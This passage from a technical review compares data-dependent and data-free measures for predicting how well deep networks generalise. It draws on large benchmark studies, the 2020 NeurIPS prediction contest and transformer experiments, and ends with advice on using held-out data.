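When networks differ in batch size, learning rate or weight decay, neither kind of measure ranks them much better than a rule of thumb based on those settings. The measures are more useful when the settings are unknown, or when the networks were trained with different optimisers, where the rule of thumb fails.

Both data-dependent and data-free measures failed to predict the effect of dropout. More dropout almost always reduced the generalisation gap, but it also tended to increase the weight norms, so norm-based measures often ranked the networks backwards. Plain worst-case sharpness also ranked them backwards, with a tau of −0.32.

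Dziugaite and colleagues varied the learning rate over five values between 0.001 and 0.01. Ten of their 24 measures use no training images, and the other 14 use margins or sharpness. Norm-based measures predicted generalisation better than the others when the learning rate changed. This agrees with the result for stable rank, but not with the path norm's score of 0.04 in the table. Differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement. For example, Dziugaite and colleagues used no dropout or weight decay and trained with a single optimiser.

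Another comparison uses the public networks of the 2020 contest, which Charles Martin scored with sharpness and SVD smoothing on the contest forum, and later with alpha in his paper with Mahoney. The table averages tau within groups of networks of equal depth, with signs set so that a positive value means the right order.

| Networks | Sharpness | SVD smoothing | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, six groups | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
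| SVHN, three groups | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

On CIFAR-10, the two data-dependent measures ranked about 85% of pairs correctly, and alpha about 70%. On SVHN, alpha did as well as sharpness and better than smoothing. Differences in weight decay may explain alpha's better result on SVHN, where there are only three groups.

Two recent studies also suggest that data-free measures can compete with data-dependent ones when only optimiser settings vary. On the VGG13 networks of Cheng and colleagues, the path norm alone ranked fewer pairs of networks in the wrong order than sharpness under large disturbances did.

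*Position* compares how fragile the measures are, meaning how much their values shift when training changes in ways that should hardly matter. The median fragility over its six pairings of data set and architecture, where zero means no shift, is 0.17 for stable rank, 0.23 for the inverse margin, 0.24 for adaptive average-case flatness, which corrects for weight size, and 0.49 for the plain version. This correction halves the fragility of flatness, but stable rank is still steadier. Low fragility is necessary but not enough for a measure to be useful, since the number of parameters scores exactly zero but can't predict which of two networks of the same size generalises better.

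### Depth and width

In Jiang and colleagues' collection of networks, deeper networks nearly always had smaller gaps, so a measure can score about 0.9 on depth just by falling as layers are added. The path norm and the Frobenius measure do this. The number of parameters rises with depth and scores −0.91. Stable rank fails similarly because it is a sum over layers and grows with their number. Dividing it by the number of layers might fix this, which would be easy to test on any collection of networks of different depths.

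High scores on depth did not carry over to the networks of Dziugaite and colleagues, which had between two and six blocks of three convolutional layers. On CIFAR-10, no measure was much better than chance on average when only the depth changed. Adaptive average-case flatness did well when the depth went from three blocks to four but failed completely from four to five. Almost all its failures came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted heavily. On SVHN alone, some measures held up in about 90% of the environments, and the path norm, which needs no data, showed strong signs of robustness.

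Dziugaite and colleagues point out that most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout and theirs did not. The relation between depth and generalisation therefore depends on the rest of the training recipe. A measure that scored 0.9 on depth in one collection may reflect only that deeper networks generalised better in that collection.

Width is a poor test of any measure because it hardly affects the gap in these collections. When only width changes, even the true gap with 2 points of noise added reaches a tau of only 0.34. Few of Dziugaite and colleagues' width environments had differences large enough to count, and in those every measure had a robust sign-error close to 1. Filtering out the noise lowered the average sign-error of many measures, so studies that skip this step probably understate how well measures work in general.

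### Amount of training data and label noise

Dziugaite and colleagues trained networks on sets of 6,250 to 50,000 images. Larger sets usually gave a smaller error, and most measures predicted this.

This success comes largely from the formula. Each measure has the form √(C/n), where C is the complexity of the network and n is the number of examples. Even if C were the same for every network, the measure would fall as n rises, so it would be right whenever more data helps. The failures are more informative, because the measure can rise with n only if C grows faster than n. Going from 6,250 to 50,000 images multiplies n by 8, so C must grow more than eightfold. When C is the product of the layers' squared Frobenius norms, this happens in a six-layer network if each squared norm grows by a little over 41%, because 1.41⁶ is about 8. Dziugaite and colleagues found such failures mostly among shallow,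 narrow networks, probably because small networks need larger weights to fit more images.

None of the three large comparisons varied label noise. The closest evidence comes from earlier experiments with random labels. Neyshabur and colleagues found that norms did better than sharpness, and Staats and colleagues found that truncation removed memorised labels. Jiang and colleagues warn against relying on such tests, because random labels change the data set artificially.

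### New networks and new data in the 2020 contest

The contest tested whether measures carry over to networks that their designers had never seen. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) set out the rules in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training images and returned one number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with a larger generalisation gap. The code did not have to use the images, so data-free measures could compete. The organisers removed dropout layers from the networks and did not reveal the optimiser. During development, the code had to process each network in about five minutes on a GPU.

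| Stage | Task | Training images | Type of network | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1 | CIFAR-10 | VGG-like | none listed |
| Public | 2 | SVHN | network in network | none listed |
| Development | 4 and 5 | 40% of CINIC-10 | fully convolutional, with and without batch normalisation | none listed |
| Hidden | 6 | Oxford Flowers, 102 classes | network in network | half of the examples |
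| Hidden | 7 | Oxford Pets, 37 classes | network in network | half of the examples |
| Hidden | 8 | Fashion-MNIST | VGG-like | none listed |
| Hidden | 9 | CIFAR-10 | network in network | flips and crops |

The score was the smallest normalised conditional mutual information over different choices of known settings, averaged over the tasks. In the simple case where either network of a pair is equally likely to have the larger gap, a measure that orders a share p of the pairs correctly scores 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The score is about 0.10 if 69% of pairs are in the right order, and about 0.005 if 54% are.

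When charlesmartin14 ran the sharpness baseline on the public tasks, it scored 0.104 on SVHN and 0.005 on CIFAR-10. Yet within groups of CIFAR-10 networks of equal depth, its tau was between 0.49 and 0.82. This is probably because the score is the minimum over different choices of known settings. If sharpness ranks networks well within each architecture but poorly across architectures, the choice that does not fix the architecture gives a value near zero, which becomes the score. The contest therefore gave low scores to measures that work only within one architecture, even though many users compare only networks of the same architecture.

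In the 2019 study, adaptive worst-case sharpness scored 0.054 and the path norm scored 0.024. By the same conversion, these scores are equivalent to ordering about 64% and 59% of pairs correctly. The oracle with 5 points of noise scored 0.050.

The winning entry, described in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020), used training data. Instead of sharpness or smoothing, it measures how well the signals inside the network group training images by class as the images pass through.

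*Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020), another entry that used data, compares several measures of how well a network withstands noise. One of them clearly beat the entry's other measures on the hidden tasks, although it did poorly on the Fashion-MNIST task. Other measures had done better on the public and development tasks, so the public scores did not predict which measure would do best on the hidden ones.

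Several features of the contest could produce such reversals. The hidden tasks introduced new data sets, some with many more classes. Three of the four also used networks trained on altered images, unlike the public tasks. Such networks may not be at a minimum of the loss on the original images, so measures that use those images may behave differently. The hidden collections were small. The settings of task 9 allow 32 combinations, and fixing two settings with two values each leaves four groups of eight networks, or 28 pairs per group. With so few pairs, chance can change a minimum score considerably.

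Tuning on the public networks adds to the problem. In *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning*, Mežnar and Škrlj (2020) used an automatic search to find the best combination of simple measures on the public data, and their entry finished eighth. The organisers wanted robust and general measures, according to *Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization* (2021), but 150 public networks from two data sets are too few to tell a general measure from one that fits them by chance.

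### Test error instead of the gap

Language models rarely fit their training data as closely as the image classifiers above, because their training sets are too large. Ranking them by the gap between training and test error can therefore give a different order from ranking them by test error alone, and the choice between data-dependent and data-free measures depends on which of these the measure is meant to predict.

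*Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (Yang, Theisen and colleagues, 2022) compares 28 measures, 12 of which need data, on transformers. Yang, Theisen and colleagues trained 360 models on WMT14, a standard translation data set, and varied the amount of data, the model size and the optimiser settings. They also used measures that need no data to rank 51 published models from eight families, including BERT and GPT-2. Their tests covered well-tuned models, one model at different stages of training, and models trained with different settings.

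The measures based on margins and PAC-Bayes bounds, including sharpness, predicted the generalisation gap well, but none predicted test error satisfactorily. Models with smaller gaps often had higher test errors. Measures of the shape of the weight spectrum, such as alpha, predicted model quality better than norms did.

Yang and colleagues also tried other curves for the spectrum, including a power law with an exponential cut-off, in which the density of eigenvalues around x is proportional to x^(−β)e^(−λx). This curve was more robust than the pure power law for models with poor training settings. They started the fit at the peak of the eigenvalue histogram instead of searching for the best starting point, which was faster and gave more stable results.

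There are reasons for caution about the advantage of the data-free measures. Martin and Mahoney, who developed alpha, co-wrote the paper, so an independent repetition would be valuable. More seriously, the 28 measures do not include the training loss, which takes a single pass over the data to compute and may alone predict much of the test error when models differ in how well they fit their training data. Sharpness is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it aims to predict only the gap between training and test error. Anyone who can compute sharpness can also compute the training error, so a fairer test would compare alpha with the sum of the training error and the predicted gap.

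That sum requires a predicted gap in points, whereas most studies score only rankings. Dziugaite and colleagues tested numerical predictions by fitting a formula aC + b for each measure C to the gaps of all their networks, choosing a and b to minimise the worst error over the 1,000 settings. Many measures beat a formula that predicts the same gap for every network. The best were the path norm, which is data-free, and some of the data-dependent PAC-Bayes measures. Because a and b were fitted to the true gaps of the same networks used for evaluation, the results show what a well-calibrated measure could achieve. A new collection of networks would need its own calibration.

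There is little evidence comparing the two kinds of measure on fine-tuned models. Yang and colleagues report that further tests on other data sets, including the sentence task MNLI, support their main findings. Andriushchenko and colleagues found no useful relation between sharpness and generalisation in fine-tuned CLIP and BERT models, but they did not test alpha on them.

### Networks with a reset layer

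Data-dependent measures have their clearest advantage when part of a network is broken. In the reset experiments, alpha did not distinguish a layer returned to its starting values from one filled with new random values. The first kind of reset often did little harm, while the second ruined the MNIST networks. An appendix of *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* reports that data-dependent measures did account for the difference. It links this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large network contains a small part that would train well on its own from its starting weights. The findings also held for both kinds of reset in Pythia-1B, a language model whose starting weights are available.

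From this, Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should prioritise data-based measures until better data-free ones exist. But their test is easy for any measure that runs the network. A network whose accuracy has fallen to chance will also do badly on its training examples, so training accuracy alone would identify it. Ranking healthy networks is harder, and the results above favour data-based measures much less on that task.

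### Cost, and when to use held-out data instead

The best sharpness measure also takes some of the most computation, because searching for the largest tolerable disturbance means repeating the gradient ascent at many sizes. Ten sizes with 20 steps each require about 200 forward and 200 backward passes. On 5,000 training images, the network processes about a million images in each direction. Stable rank takes one SVD per layer and no GPU. The gradient with respect to the input takes one forward and one backward pass, but it scored 0.34, compared with 0.51 for the search.

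Testing on 225 held-out images takes 225 forward evaluations. By the noisy-oracle comparison, it ranks networks about as well as that million-image search when one setting changes at a time, and much better than the search when all settings vary together. It also works for dropout, where every measure in the table does much worse than the rule of thumb. Because it measures test error directly, it doesn't matter how well each network fits its training data. If a few hundred labelled examples are available, held-out testing is usually better than both kinds of measure.

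Setting aside labelled images can be difficult. Oxford Flowers has 102 classes, so holding out five images per class takes 510 of them. In such cases, using the training data helps most when the networks differ in depth or their training settings are unknown, and adaptive worst-case sharpness has the best record. If the networks share an architecture and differ mainly in learning rate, batch size or weight decay, stable rank did about as well on both data sets of Jiang and colleagues with a tiny fraction of the computation. For published language models with no available data, the shape of the weight spectrum has the most support, though most of it comes from the people who proposed the measure.

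Choosing a measure by its published scores is risky, because every measure that Dziugaite and colleagues tested failed completely in at least one setting, and the ranking of measures on the contest's public tasks was reversed on its hidden tasks. Checking a measure on one's own networks requires held-out data to measure their test errors. A sensible compromise is to set aside a small labelled sample, use it to check the measure on a few trial networks, and then retrain on all the data with the settings that came out best.
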